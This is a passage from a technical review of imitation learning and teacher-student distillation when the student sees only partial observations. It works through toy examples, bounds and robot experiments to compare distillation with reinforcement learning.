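| Left hip, angular velocity | 0.81 | Balance point, z | 0.020 |
| Right shoulder (first axis), angular velocity | 0.69 | Balance point, y | 0.034 |
| Right shoulder (second axis), angular velocity | 0.67 | Balance point, x | 0.044 |
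| Right ankle, angular velocity | 0.64 | Left knee, joint angle | 0.045 |

The networks estimated an elbow's angle almost perfectly, but their estimates of an ankle's speed were little better than guessing the average. Speed has to be inferred from the difference between images, so small errors in two estimated angles can become a large error in the speed.

These errors are evidence against perfect decodability, but they don't disprove it. As Song and colleagues point out, the networks may have been too small, badly trained or short of data. The networks also received no past actions, which could matter for the speeds in particular, because the forces a robot applies to its joints help determine how fast they move. A student that remembered its own actions might infer speeds that the images alone don't show.

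The early errors can't come from forgotten images, because at step 3 a network with a window of five images has seen everything since the start of the episode. Song and colleagues suggest that the robots start in widely varying poses, some of which hide limbs from the camera, and that the teacher soon brings them into a steadier, more visible motion.

The later improvement probably comes from a change in the set of states the network has to tell apart. Once the teacher has settled into a regular walk, the state is easier to predict from any given image. The exponential fall in the theorem is an unlikely explanation, even though these simulators have deterministic dynamics, because the networks have short windows. A network with a window of five images has no more evidence to combine at step 200 than at step 5. A student that stumbles more often than the teacher may meet harder cases, which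 the test didn't include because all its recordings came from the teacher.

Song and colleagues also doubt that the networks were failing only on parts of the state that don't affect the teacher's choice of action, because limb speeds matter for walking and because separate networks trained to predict the teacher's actions also made substantial errors. Those networks could have failed for the same reasons as the state predictors, so their errors don't settle the question. A more convincing test would be to give the networks past actions and keep increasing the data and the network size until the error stopped falling. The remaining error would be a better estimate of how much of the state the history leaves undetermined.

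## What the student learns when the teacher's action is ambiguous

Even a student that computes the exact probability of each hidden state may be unable to predict the teacher's action. Suppose the observations so far imply a 90% chance that the hidden bit is 1. The teacher, which sees the bit, names 1 in about 90% of such cases and 0 in the rest. The training data therefore contain both answers for the same history, and no student can match the teacher every time. What the student learns depends on how the training loss penalizes mismatches, and the reward it loses depends on what other actions are available.

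### Log loss and the averaged teacher

Students that choose from a fixed list of actions usually train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the teacher's action. For one history with belief b, let p(a) be the student's probability for action a. The expected loss is

−Σₛ b(s) Σₐ π_teacher(a | s) · ln p(a) = −Σₐ π̄(a) · ln p(a)

where π̄(a) = Σₛ b(s) · π_teacher(a | s)

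The right-hand side depends on the individual states only through π̄, the teacher's action distribution averaged over the belief. By Gibbs' inequality, the loss is smallest when p equals π̄. Weihs and colleagues call this policy averaging. In the example, the ideal student outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1.

The result assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent π̄ and that the training data pair each history with states in the proportions given by the belief. The second assumption fails for recordings of the teacher, because the teacher's past actions reveal information about the state.

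Some loss remains even at the optimum. Measuring the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which differs from log loss only by a term the student can't affect, gives

Σₛ b(s) · D(π_teacher(· | s) ‖ p) = D(π̄ ‖ p) + I(action; state)

Training can bring the first term on the right to zero. The second term is the mutual information between the teacher's action and the state, given the history. It measures how much knowing the state would improve a prediction of the action, and it does not depend on the student. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for language models. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) adds that the ideal student's actions are at least as random as the teacher's are on average.

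If the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, the remaining loss is the entropy of π̄. It is 0.325 when the student is 90% sure of the action and ln 2, or 0.693, when two actions are equally likely. A perfectly trained student's loss can therefore flatten well above zero.

The remaining loss doesn't measure lost reward. Suppose the teacher passes a pillar on the left in one state and on the right in another, although both routes are equally good in both states. A student that can't tell the states apart has a remaining loss of 0.693 but earns the full reward whichever side it picks.

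### Squared error and the pillar

Robot actions are often continuous, such as a steering angle or the force at a joint, and many developers train on squared error. If the student outputs a single action f, and the teacher's action a has mean ā given the history, then

E[(f − a)²] = (f − ā)² + Var(a)

The ideal student outputs the mean action, and the remaining loss is the variance of the teacher's action. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on imitating drivers, points out that the mean need not be an action anyone demonstrated.

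Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar with an exit beyond it, either to the left or to the right. The teacher knows where the exit is and steers −1 for left or +1 for right. Any angle between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the pillar. A student that outputs the mean of the teacher's possible angles steers 0 if it considers both sides equally likely, and drives straight into the pillar. If it is 70% sure that the exit is on the left, it steers −0.4 and still crashes. It gets past only when it is more than 75% sure of one side. A student trained with log loss to choose between the two angles would never hit the pillar, and at worst would go the long way round.

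*ABC* (2022) describes an experiment with this kind of failure. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a square. Some of its training recordings head for the top left corner and others for the bottom right. An obstacle ends the episode on contact, so the agent must commit to a direction at the start. Behaviour cloning predicted the mean of the two directions and earned no meaningful reward on the mixed recordings. *Diffusion-2BC* notes that a real network may settle on one of the demonstrated actions instead of the mean, which would get the robot past the pillar.

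Having the network output a probability distribution helps only if the distribution can have two peaks. A single bell curve fitted to the two steering angles by log loss has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 38% of the angles drawn from it lead to a collision with the pillar.

Generative policies, which turn random noise into an action, can produce separate peaks. But *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the action changes smoothly with the noise, some noise values must produce actions between the peaks. For example, if the steering angle can change by at most 4 for each unit of standard Gaussian noise, about 10% of samples still hit the pillar when both sides are equally likely. To reduce this to 1%, the network must let the angle change ten times as much per unit of noise.

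Even a perfect generative policy would only reproduce π̄. That is enough when several actions are valid for the same observation, which is the problem Datres and colleagues study. When only one action is right and the hidden state determines which, the policy chooses wrongly as often as any other student that samples from π̄.

The difference between the two losses also makes the evidence from Song and colleagues harder to interpret. Their theory concerns a student that samples from π̄, but they train their simulated robots on squared error, which favours the mean action. The difference may be small for walking, because the mean of two similar joint movements is probably a sensible movement. It would matter more in a task where the robot must choose between clearly different manoeuvres.

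### Sampling or taking the most likely action

The redrawn bit shows what averaging costs. With q = 0.1, the teacher earns 1 and the best observation-only policy, which names whatever the sensor shows, earns 0.9. The ideal log-loss student names the displayed value with probability 0.9 and the other value with probability 0.1. It is right when it follows a correct reading or contradicts a wrong one, so its return is

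0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The student's return is 0.18 below the teacher's. It loses 0.1 because it sees only observations and 0.08 because it imitates the teacher instead of maximizing return. Song and colleagues use the same problem in their seminar slides to separate distillation from reinforcement learning.

The reward lost through imitation is easy to recover here. If the trained student always takes its most likely action instead of sampling, it names what the sensor shows and earns 0.9. The averaged distribution contained everything the student needed, and the loss came from sampling from it.

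This also explains the factor of 2 in Song and colleagues' bound. Let ε_act be the action-prediction error for one history, and suppose the teacher is deterministic. The most likely action differs from the teacher's with probability ε_act. A sampled action differs with probability 1 − Σₐ π̄(a)², which is at most 2 · ε_act. For the redrawn bit, the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.18.

Always taking the most likely action can lower the student's chance of success in a task with several attempts. In the three-door example, the cloned student samples a door at each of its two attempts and succeeds with probability 5/9. If it always took its most likely action, it would try the same door twice and succeed with probability 1/3.

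### An action the teacher never shows

Suppose the state is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the student can't tell which. Naming the state correctly earns 1 and naming it wrongly earns 0. A third, safe action earns 0.9 in both states. The teacher always names the state correctly and earns 1, so it never takes the safe action.

- A student that samples from π̄ earns 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
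- A student that takes the most likely action always names A and earns 0.8.
- The best observation-only policy takes the safe action and earns 0.9.

No rule for choosing from π̄ can recover the last 0.1 of reward, because π̄ gives the safe action a probability of zero. More data would only confirm that the teacher never takes it. Reinforcement learning would find it after trying each action a few times, since the safe action earns 0.9 rather than 0.8. The safe action is best whenever the student is less than 90% sure of the state.

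The four-door problem that Weihs and colleagues use to motivate ADVISOR has the same structure, except that the safe action is hard to find. Only the door with the code is safe for a student that doesn't know where the prize is, and the teacher never opens it. In their experiments, the code had ten digits with three possible values each, giving 59,049 combinations. Students trained by imitation alone scored −0.59, close to the −2/3 expected from opening the other doors at random. Students trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 0, because they learned to avoid the bad doors but didn't find the code. Students trained with ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible for a student, so the gap that remained under reinforcement learning came from the failed search.

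A student that averaged the teacher's values instead of its actions would easily find the safe action. QMDP, the 1995 planning method, averages values this way and gets 0.8 for naming A, 0.2 for naming B and 0.9 for the safe action, so it picks the safe action. The teacher's actions show which action is best in each state but not how close the others come in value.

### The proof that copying can fail with unlimited data

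Missing information about the stakes can also do harm when there is no third action. This missing information explains why, in Proposition 3.1 of Cai and colleagues (from the first section), a distilled student can fall at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4 short of the best observation-only policy.

The sensor in their construction errs in one direction only. In state 1, it always shows the first observation. In state 2, it shows the second observation with probability γ and the first with probability 1 − γ. Cai and colleagues choose the starting probabilities so that after the first observation both states are equally likely. The rewards are lopsided:

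| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | ε |

The teacher takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2, even though the correct action in state 2 may earn almost nothing. After the first observation, the distilled student takes each action half the time and earns (1 + ε)/4 on average, whereas always taking action 1 would earn 1/2. The difference is (1 − ε)/4, and the first observation appears with probability at least 1 − γ, which gives the bound.

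With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the first observation appears a third of the time and the true gap is 0.075, compared with a bound of 0.045.

The choice of loss matters slightly more than the proposition suggests. The proof shows that an even split minimises the mismatch and is the only minimum for strictly convex measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under total variation distance, every mixture of the two actions has the same loss, so training does not favour the even split or the better action.

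Taking the most likely action doesn't reliably fix this either. The two actions are exactly tied, so the choice depends on how the student breaks ties. If state 2 had a probability of 51%, the student would always take action 2 and earn 0.51 × 0.1 = 0.051, while action 1 would earn 0.49 and sampling about 0.27. Taking the most likely action recovers all the reward lost to imitation for the redrawn bit, where both mistakes are equally bad, but it increases the loss here.

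### Why a teacher that knows the answer never looks

The student cannot reduce its uncertainty in any of these one-step examples, but it can in the tiger-door problem, a classic test case. Li and colleagues describe the two-door version from the discussion of state-only critics. Listening carries a penalty of 0.1 and reveals which door gives a reward of 1. The other door has a tiger behind it.

The teacher knows which door is safe, so it opens that door without listening, which would only reduce its reward by 0.1. Averaged over the student's belief, the teacher opens each door half the time and never listens. A student that copies this behaviour earns 0.5 on average, while one that listens first would earn 0.9. The information cost is the 0.1 penalty for listening, and the imitation cost is the remaining 0.4. If the penalty were only 0.01, the information cost would fall to 0.01 and the imitation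 cost would rise to 0.49, because the best student would earn 0.99 and the distilled student would still earn 0.5.

DAgger doesn't solve the problem, because at the start of an episode the teacher always recommends opening a door, whoever is acting. A student that had just listened would know where the tiger was and would copy the teacher perfectly, but nothing in its training leads it to listen.

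The decoding error here depends on the policy. It is 0.5 when the student opens a door without listening and zero after it has listened. Measuring the error while the distilled student acts would make the ambiguity look impossible to remove, although the student could remove it entirely by giving up 0.1 of reward to listen.

QMDP listens in this problem, but for the wrong reason. It assumes that the state will become visible after any action, so it values listening at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and opening a door at 0.5. If the agent could also wait without penalty, QMDP would value waiting at 1, and the agent would keep waiting without learning anything.

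In the corridor from the discussion of ADVISOR, a student that never looks for the goal can take much longer to reach it. Suppose the goal is ten cells from the start, and the student sees only one cell in each direction but remembers what it has seen. The teacher takes 10 steps. The best observation-only policy picks a direction, keeps to it until it can see the end, and turns back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The distilled student moves left or right at random at each step until it happens to see an end and so learns where the goal is. It needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

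Weihs and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional version by varying how far teacher and student could see. For each combination, they trained 25 students by behaviour cloning and measured the length of 200 episodes per student. When teacher and student could see equally far, the students performed close to the best possible for their range of vision. A teacher that could see even slightly further produced much worse students, although the largest differences in vision didn't always produce the worst ones. A teacher with the same range of vision as the student has to search for the goal, so its actions show the student how to search.

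### What reward can recover

The shortfall in these examples divides as follows:

| Example | Information cost | Imitation cost, sampling | Imitation cost, most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn bit, q = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Safe action | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Cai and colleagues, γ = 0.8, ε = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 or 0.15, depending on the tie |
| Tiger door | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

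Reinforcement learning from observations can remove everything in the last two columns, because it compares actions by the reward they earn under the student's own uncertainty. It can't reduce the information cost, but a better sensor could. In the tiger-door problem, for example, such a sensor would show where the tiger is without the penalty for listening.

*PAST* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives an example showing that the imitation cost can be almost the entire reward even when the information cost is zero. The student writes a string of bits and succeeds if they are all the same. It starts by choosing each bit with a fair coin toss. The teacher knows a hidden random bit and writes it at every position, so it always succeeds. The student's earlier bits carry no information about the hidden bit, so the teacher's action, averaged over the hidden bit, is a fair coin toss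 at every position. The student already chooses its bits this way, so training changes nothing. With ten bits, it succeeds 0.2% of the time, although it could succeed every time by repeating its first bit.

Behaviour cloning would work in this case. Latching would make the student repeat its first bit, and the reward depends only on whether the bits agree, so it doesn't matter that the first bit is a guess. In the fixed-bit example, by contrast, latching ruins the cloned student.

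Such large failures require a lot of ambiguity about the teacher's action. At a single step with a reward between 0 and 1, a student that takes the most likely action earns at most ε_act less than a deterministic teacher, and one that samples earns at most 2 · ε_act less. In the noisy-sensor model with δ = 0.01, these limits are 0.01 and 0.02, and they include the reward lost both to missing information and to imitating the teacher. Almost every observation in that model identifies the state, so the student also has little to gain from looking for more information. Song and colleagues note that some assumption of this kind is needed to rule out problems like the tiger door.

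## Does the error add up over an episode?

A student that departs from its teacher at 1% of steps will do so about ten times in a 1,000-step episode, and will match the teacher for a whole episode only about once in 23,000 attempts. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the history determines the state. Without that assumption, the total loss depends on whether the student's uncertainty about the state shrinks during the episode and on how much damage one wrong action does.

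### Replacing the teacher one step at a time

Song and colleagues bound the total loss with a lemma that holds in any POMDP (their Lemma 3.1). The student in the lemma samples a state from its belief and takes the teacher's action in that state. This is the same as sampling from π̄, the teacher's actions averaged over the belief.

The proof starts with the teacher choosing every action, then replaces the teacher with the student one step at a time. After k replacements, the student chooses the first k actions and the teacher chooses the rest. After H replacements, the student chooses every action.

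Handover k changes only who chooses action k. The teacher would act on the true state s, while the student acts on a state s′ drawn from its belief. If s′ equals s, the two actions can be the same. Given the history, s and s′ are independent draws from that belief. They can differ only if at least one of them isn't the most likely state, and the probability of this is at most twice the decoding error. The teacher chooses every later action with or without handover k, so no further difference arises.

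The student has to take over the early actions first, because the belief formula is correct only if the student, not the teacher, chose the actions in the history.

So far the student has used the exact belief b. A real student may use a different one, b̃, because it sees only a window. At each step, this changes its action with probability at most Σₛ |b(s) − b̃(s)|. Adding everything up gives

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2 · Σ_h ε_h + Σ_h E[Σₛ |b_h(s) − b̃_h(s)|]

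where ε_h is the decoding error while the student with the exact belief acts, and the expectation E is over the histories that the real student produces.

The lemma gives very different bounds for the two extreme versions of the hidden bit. With the fixed bit and q = 0.1, the decoding errors fall so quickly that their sum never exceeds 0.29, so the loss is at most about 0.56 for any H. With the redrawn bit, the decoding error is 0.1 at every step, so the bound is 0.2H. This reaches 1 after five steps and is uninformative beyond that, because no student can lose more than the whole return.

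Even 0.56 greatly overstates the loss for the fixed bit, because the lemma assumes that any mismatch loses the entire episode's reward. In this problem, a wrong answer reduces the reward by only 1/H. The student with the exact belief gives at most 0.56 wrong answers per episode on average, so over 100 steps it loses at most 0.0056 on average.

### Deterministic dynamics

For the noisy-sensor model with deterministic dynamics, Song and colleagues combine the lemma with their bounds on decoding error and belief contraction. Their Theorem 4.1 covers the variant of Forward that takes random actions before each training example. With unlimited data and a window of length L, its student satisfies

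J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ O(δ) + 2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2)

The O(δ) part, a constant times δ, comes from the decoding error. It doesn't depend on H because the bound on each step's decoding error shrinks geometrically, and the sum of these bounds stays finite however many steps there are.

The part that grows with H comes from the window. The student's window covers only the last L steps, and the resulting error in its belief need not shrink as the episode goes on. A longer window reduces this part quickly. For S = 100 and δ = 0.01, adding one frame to the window offsets making the episode 3.5 times as long. In an episode of 1,000 steps, this part is about 0.82 with a window of 8 and about 0.07 with a window of 10.

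The constant hidden in O(δ) is very large. The proof allows an error of δ for each of the first six steps and sums a geometric series from the seventh. With the constant C = 1,728 from the bound on decoding error, the total is at most 6,924 · δ. But this calculation requires δ to be below 1/110,592. For any larger δ, the proof uses a bound of 110,592 · δ, which holds only because the total variation distance can't exceed 1. As the proof stands, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a sensor that errs once in 100,000 readings.

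Some of this comes from looseness in the final step. Adding up the step-by-step bounds directly for δ = 0.0001 gives about 0.007 for an episode of any length. But when δ is 1/1,728 or more, those bounds stop shrinking, and their sum grows with H. For a sensor that is wrong 1% of the time, the theorem therefore doesn't rule out a loss that builds up throughout the episode, even under deterministic dynamics. In the fixed-bit example, the true sum stays small even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time.

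Song and colleagues also prove a version for limited data. Keeping the additional loss below ε requires a number of training episodes for each step that grows in proportion to H²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, and exponentially with L. The H² arises because each of the H steps may add only ε/H to the loss, and halving the fitting error takes four times as much data.

### Random dynamics

No such guarantee is possible for stochastic dynamics in general. Song and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 5.1 using the redrawn bit.

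The teacher gives the correct value at all H steps with probability 1. A policy that sees only observations can learn about the current bit only from the current reading, because earlier bits give no information about it. Its next answer is right with probability at most 1 − q, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, so it gets all H answers right with probability at most (1 − q)^H.

The total variation distance is at least the gap between these two probabilities of a perfect episode:

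distance between the teacher's and the student's episodes ≥ 1 − (1 − q)^H

With q = 0.1 and H = 20, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The window length doesn't appear in it, so a longer memory can't help. The distance grows roughly in proportion to δH when δH is small, and approaches 1 for long episodes.

Song and colleagues concede that an environment where each state is independent of the last is unrealistic. The argument holds with much less randomness. Suppose the bit flips with probability 0.01 and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. Even a student told the previous value of the bit would be wrong at least 1% of the time, by the min(p, q) limit on decoding error. The chance of 100 correct answers in a row is therefore at most 0.9 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.33, and the distance from the teacher is at least 0.67. Yet the best student would earn about 0.97, because it would rarely be wrong at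 any one step.

### When a mismatch costs reward

When the bit is redrawn at each step, a policy can also fail to match the teacher over a whole episode and still earn a high return. Over 20 steps, the best observation-only policy almost always departs from the teacher at least once, but its expected return is still 0.9. The student that samples from π̄ gets 0.82. Both figures are the same for any episode length H, because a wrong answer lowers the return by only 1/H and the next step has a new bit.

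One change to the rules makes the errors compound. Suppose the first wrong answer ends all further reward. Song and colleagues mention this kind of variant in their slides, where an absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave, raises the distilled student's loss from order δ to order δH. A policy that is right with probability r at each step now earns

(r + r² + … + r^H) / H

because it is paid at step h only if its first h answers are all right. For the best observation-only policy r is 0.9, and for the sampling student it is 0.82:

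| Steps H | Least possible distance from the teacher's episodes | Best observation-only return | Sampling student's return | Imitation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The teacher earns 1 in every row. At 20 steps the sampling student earns 0.78 less, and 0.60 of that gap is information cost. Compounding therefore hurts the best observation-only policy, which reinforcement learning would find, as well as the distilled one. By 100 steps both earn so little that the imitation cost has shrunk again, although the best observation-only policy still earns about twice as much as the sampling student. As before, always taking the most likely action would remove the imitation cost.

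In their slides, Song and colleagues label Proposition 5.1 a lower bound for expert distillation, although it limits reinforcement learning just as much. The guarantee for distillation measures the shortfall from the teacher, which includes the loss from seeing only observations. The guarantee for reinforcement learning uses a different comparator and leaves that loss out. In the 20-step example, a perfect reinforcement learner would have an error of zero by its own guarantee's measure and 0.60 when compared with the teacher. Song and colleagues describe the O(δ) in Theorem 4.1 as an additional term that the reinforcement learning guarantee lacks, but some of it may be a loss that no training method could avoid.

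How far a mistake spreads depends on whether the agent can recover from it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use a standard measure of this, the recoverability parameter μ. It is the most return that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over again immediately afterwards:

μ = max over states, actions and steps of [Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, a)]

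Here Q(s, a) is the expected remaining return after action a if the teacher chooses every later action. A student's total loss equals the sum of these one-step losses along its own path, which gives

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ μ · (expected number of mismatches on the student's path)

In the ordinary redrawn-bit problem, μ is 1/H and the sampling student makes 0.18H mismatches on average, so the bound is 0.18, which is exactly what the student loses. If the first mistake ends all reward, μ is 1.

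A walking robot probably lies between these extremes. Suppose it walks for 1,000 steps and a wrong action never loses more than ten steps' worth of reward, so μ = 0.01. In the noisy-sensor model with δ = 0.01, a student with the exact belief acts differently from a deterministic teacher on at most 2% of steps, or 20 times per episode. It therefore loses at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, whereas Lemma 3.1 gives a bound of 20. If one bad step could make the robot fall and stay down, μ would be close to 1 and the lemma's bound would be the best available.

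The inequality counts mismatches on the student's own path, which DAgger trains on and behaviour cloning does not.

### Latching

A cloned student can also turn one early mistake into many by misreading its own past actions. With the fixed bit, the cloned student repeats its first guess, and in 10% of episodes it is wrong at every step. It therefore averages ten wrong answers per 100 steps, compared with at most 0.56 for a student with the exact belief.

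Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, explain this latching effect through Bayes' rule. In their test problem, one of five levers is correct for the whole episode. The student pulls a lever at each step and gets feedback, sometimes wrong, on whether it was correct. The expert knows the correct lever and nearly always pulls it.

A student trained on recordings of the expert learns to treat past pulls as the expert's, even when it made them itself. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 95% of the time and each of the others 1.25% of the time. A pull is then 76-to-1 evidence for that lever over any one other lever. If the signal is wrong 20% of the time, a negative signal is only 4-to-1 evidence against it. So after pulling the wrong lever and getting a negative signal, the student favours that lever by 19 to 1, and each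 repetition makes it more certain. The correct calculation leaves out the factor of 76, because the student's own pull carries no information about the correct lever beyond the signals that led to it.

If the signal were wrong only 1% of the time, a negative signal would count 99 to 1 against the lever, enough to outweigh the student's false confidence, and the student would eventually switch. Swamy and colleagues found sharp transitions of this kind in simulation, where a small change in either error rate decided whether the cloned student ever matched the expert. When the student latched, it was right in only one episode in five, even after 2,000 steps. Students trained on their own actions matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

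Their theory gives a matching result. For a student trained on its own path, the long-run average loss depends on its mismatch with the expert late in the episode, multiplied by a measure of recoverability. For a cloned student, the bound adds up the errors from every step, and in some problems the loss is that large. Early uncertainty can therefore keep adding to a cloned student's loss indefinitely, even if the student would later have had enough evidence to identify the hidden fact.

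Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert knew. Giving the cloned student the last five steps of history made it perform worse. The student trained with DAgger did not decline sharply, and it became better at predicting the expert's actions.

Latching requires a hidden fact that persists. With the redrawn bit, the teacher's last action carries no information about the current bit, so the student has nothing to latch onto. Unlike the limit in Proposition 5.1, latching also comes from the training data, so DAgger can reduce it.

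### Longer episodes on simulated robots

Song and colleagues tested whether errors compound by distilling teachers for their walker, humanoid and dog with episode lengths from 50 to 450 steps, five times at each length. They scaled rewards so that an episode of any length earned at most 1, then divided the student's shortfall in reward by its average error in predicting the teacher's actions. This ratio would be the same at all lengths if the student lost the same fraction of reward at every step. A ratio that rises with length means that mistakes damage later steps.

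The shortfall rose strongly with episode length for behaviour cloning and more weakly for DAgger. Falls would produce this pattern, because a robot that falls at step 100 and can't get up loses no reward in a 50-step episode but 78% of it in a 450-step one. Song and colleagues attribute DAgger's weaker dependence on episode length to recoverability, since its student was trained on the teacher's corrections for its own stumbles.

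These environments had deterministic dynamics, and the networks' errors in predicting the state were largest in the first few steps. If those early errors had been the only problem and the robots had recovered from them, the scaled shortfall would have fallen as episodes got longer. Either the later errors mattered too or the early ones had lasting effects.

Foster and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the shortfall hardly depended on episode length. They trained students by behaviour cloning on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game Beamrider, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. In Beamrider, the shortfall fell slightly as episodes got longer. Their students had the same network architecture and inputs as their teachers, so some setting of the student's weights would have copied the teacher perfectly.

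They also prove that behaviour cloning needn't suffer from long episodes in this situation. If the student chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is the deterministic teacher, then after training with log loss on n recordings,

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 8 · ln(2N/β) / n

with probability at least 1 − β, when an episode's total reward is at most 1. For a million candidates and 95% confidence, 1,400 recordings bring the bound down to 0.1, whether the episodes last 50 steps or 5,000.

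The proof is based on whole episodes rather than single steps. If a candidate departs from the teacher somewhere in 10% of episodes, each recording has a 10% chance of showing a mismatch, so the candidate matches 100 recordings with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. It doesn't matter how long the episodes are, or that the recordings follow the teacher's path rather than the student's, because the two paths are the same until the first mismatch.

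This argument requires a candidate that never departs from the teacher, and there may be none when the state is hidden. In the redrawn-bit problem with 20 steps, every observation-only policy departs from the teacher in at least 88% of episodes, so recordings would soon rule out all of them. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, a 2025 paper, defines misspecification error as the part of the error that exists because the student's policy class doesn't contain the teacher. A better algorithm or more computation can't reduce it. Foster and colleagues note that if even the best candidate mismatches the teacher at a fraction ε of steps, the loss from one standard form of behaviour cloning can be as large as order Hε.

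Song and colleagues therefore suggest that behaviour cloning may get worse with longer episodes more fundamentally because the student can't represent the teacher than because data is short. The theory makes this plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing two sets of experiments that differ in several ways. Foster's walker took 17 numbers as input and used a small network, while Song's students had to interpret stacks of camera images, which takes more data. A more direct test would keep the robots and episode lengths the same and give one group of students the true state. Adding recordings until the shortfall stopped shrinking would also help separate the two causes.

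Even if misspecification is to blame, it may not come only from hidden state. The students saw three images and none of their own past actions, so a student given the full history might have copied the teacher better. In two other tasks, a driving game and a bracket-matching problem, Foster and colleagues did find larger shortfalls in longer episodes, although the student's network could represent the teacher. They attribute this to the tasks, which need a more complex policy as episodes get longer.

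Continuous actions are another possible explanation. A student choosing from a short list can match its teacher exactly, but one that outputs joint forces is nearly always slightly off, and each small deviation changes what it must respond to next. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with episode length, even when the controlled system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that guarantees like Foster's suit continuous control poorly because they require a closer match to the teacher than training can achieve. Such growth isn't inevitable, since Walker2d also has continuous actions and showed almost none. But because it can happen, a shortfall that rises with episode length doesn't by itself show that the student lacks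 information.

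## Which method does better in experiments, and at what cost?

When researchers compare a distilled student with a reinforcement learner in the same environment, the information cost cancels, so

J(reinforcement learner) − J(distilled student) = imitation cost − search loss

The search loss is how far the reinforcement learner falls short of the best observation-only policy. A distilled student can outperform the reinforcement learner even if it loses a lot by imitating the teacher, as long as the search loss is larger. The theorems bound the losses of idealised learners, but they do not estimate the search loss of the algorithms that engineers run.

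### Three simulated robots

Song and colleagues made this comparison on their running walker, walking humanoid and walking dog, with students that saw only images. For reinforcement learning they used MrQ, which trained for 50,000 episodes without the simulator's state. DAgger collected five episodes in each of 5,000 rounds, or 25,000 in total, and behaviour cloning used 2,000 recordings of the teacher. They ran each method five times on a single GPU and compared returns by wall-clock time, including the teacher's training time for DAgger and behaviour cloning.

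Without motor noise, DAgger matched or beat MrQ on every task and converged faster. Behaviour cloning did about as well on the walker but worse on the humanoid and the dog. These simulators have deterministic dynamics, so the result agrees with the guarantee for distillation. But it shows only that DAgger lost no more performance through imitation than MrQ lost through search. Both losses could have been large, especially since networks trained to predict the state from such images kept making errors.

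Song and colleagues then added random noise to every action of the humanoid and the dog, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The teacher sees where the noise has moved each limb, while the student has to infer it from the next images. Reinforcement learning clearly beat DAgger at the higher noise levels, and its advantage generally grew with the noise. Too little training is unlikely to explain DAgger's worse results, because the researchers trained it for longer at 0.1 and 0.3, where it converged more slowly.

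Song and colleagues also varied the window from two to four images. Longer windows did not help DAgger. They sometimes helped reinforcement learning, but less than the theory predicted, and training took longer. The researchers suggest that the errors in successive images may depend on each other, whereas their model assumes they are independent.

The theory fits the growing advantage better than it fits the effect of the windows. The bound on a distilled student's loss also includes the belief contraction error, which should fall as the window grows. A longer window should therefore have helped DAgger too, unless the irreducible uncertainty was large enough to hide the improvement or two images already contained nearly all the useful information. In the second case, reinforcement learning would also have had little to gain.

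### Measuring belief contraction

Song and colleagues also tried to measure belief contraction more directly. They trained a network to predict the state from the last ten images and used its output in place of the true belief. Other networks received two, three, four or five images. Each network predicted a separate Gaussian for each state variable, and the error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the short-window and ten-image predictions, averaged over 100 of the teacher's episodes.

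The error fell only slightly as the window grew. It also did not predict which robot would be hardest for reinforcement learning, since it was highest for the dog, where reinforcement learning came closest to the optimum. Adding motor noise to the humanoid made little difference. This does not contradict the theory, because the belief contraction bound holds under any dynamics.

The measurement is too crude to refute the theory. The ten-image network has errors of its own, and separate bell curves can't represent uncertainty between two poses, such as left leg forward or right leg forward. The networks received no past actions. The error also counts every state variable, including any that the reward doesn't depend on, so it could be high for a robot that is still easy to control.

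In their 2025 abstract, Song and colleagues wrote that the choice between the methods depends on how random the dynamics are, "as theoretically predicted". Their October 2026 revision keeps that wording, which is too strong for the results on window length and belief contraction.

The same revision strengthened the theory by raising the exponent in the belief contraction bound from L/9 to L/2. With δ = 0.01, each extra image reduced the old bound by less than 40% and reduces the new one by 72%. This makes the slow fall in the measured error even harder to reconcile with such an accurate sensor. The images may be much less reliable than that, which could explain the slow fall because the bound stops falling once δ reaches 1/8. Alternatively, the noisy-sensor model may not describe the images, because a single image rarely shows how fast a limb is moving.

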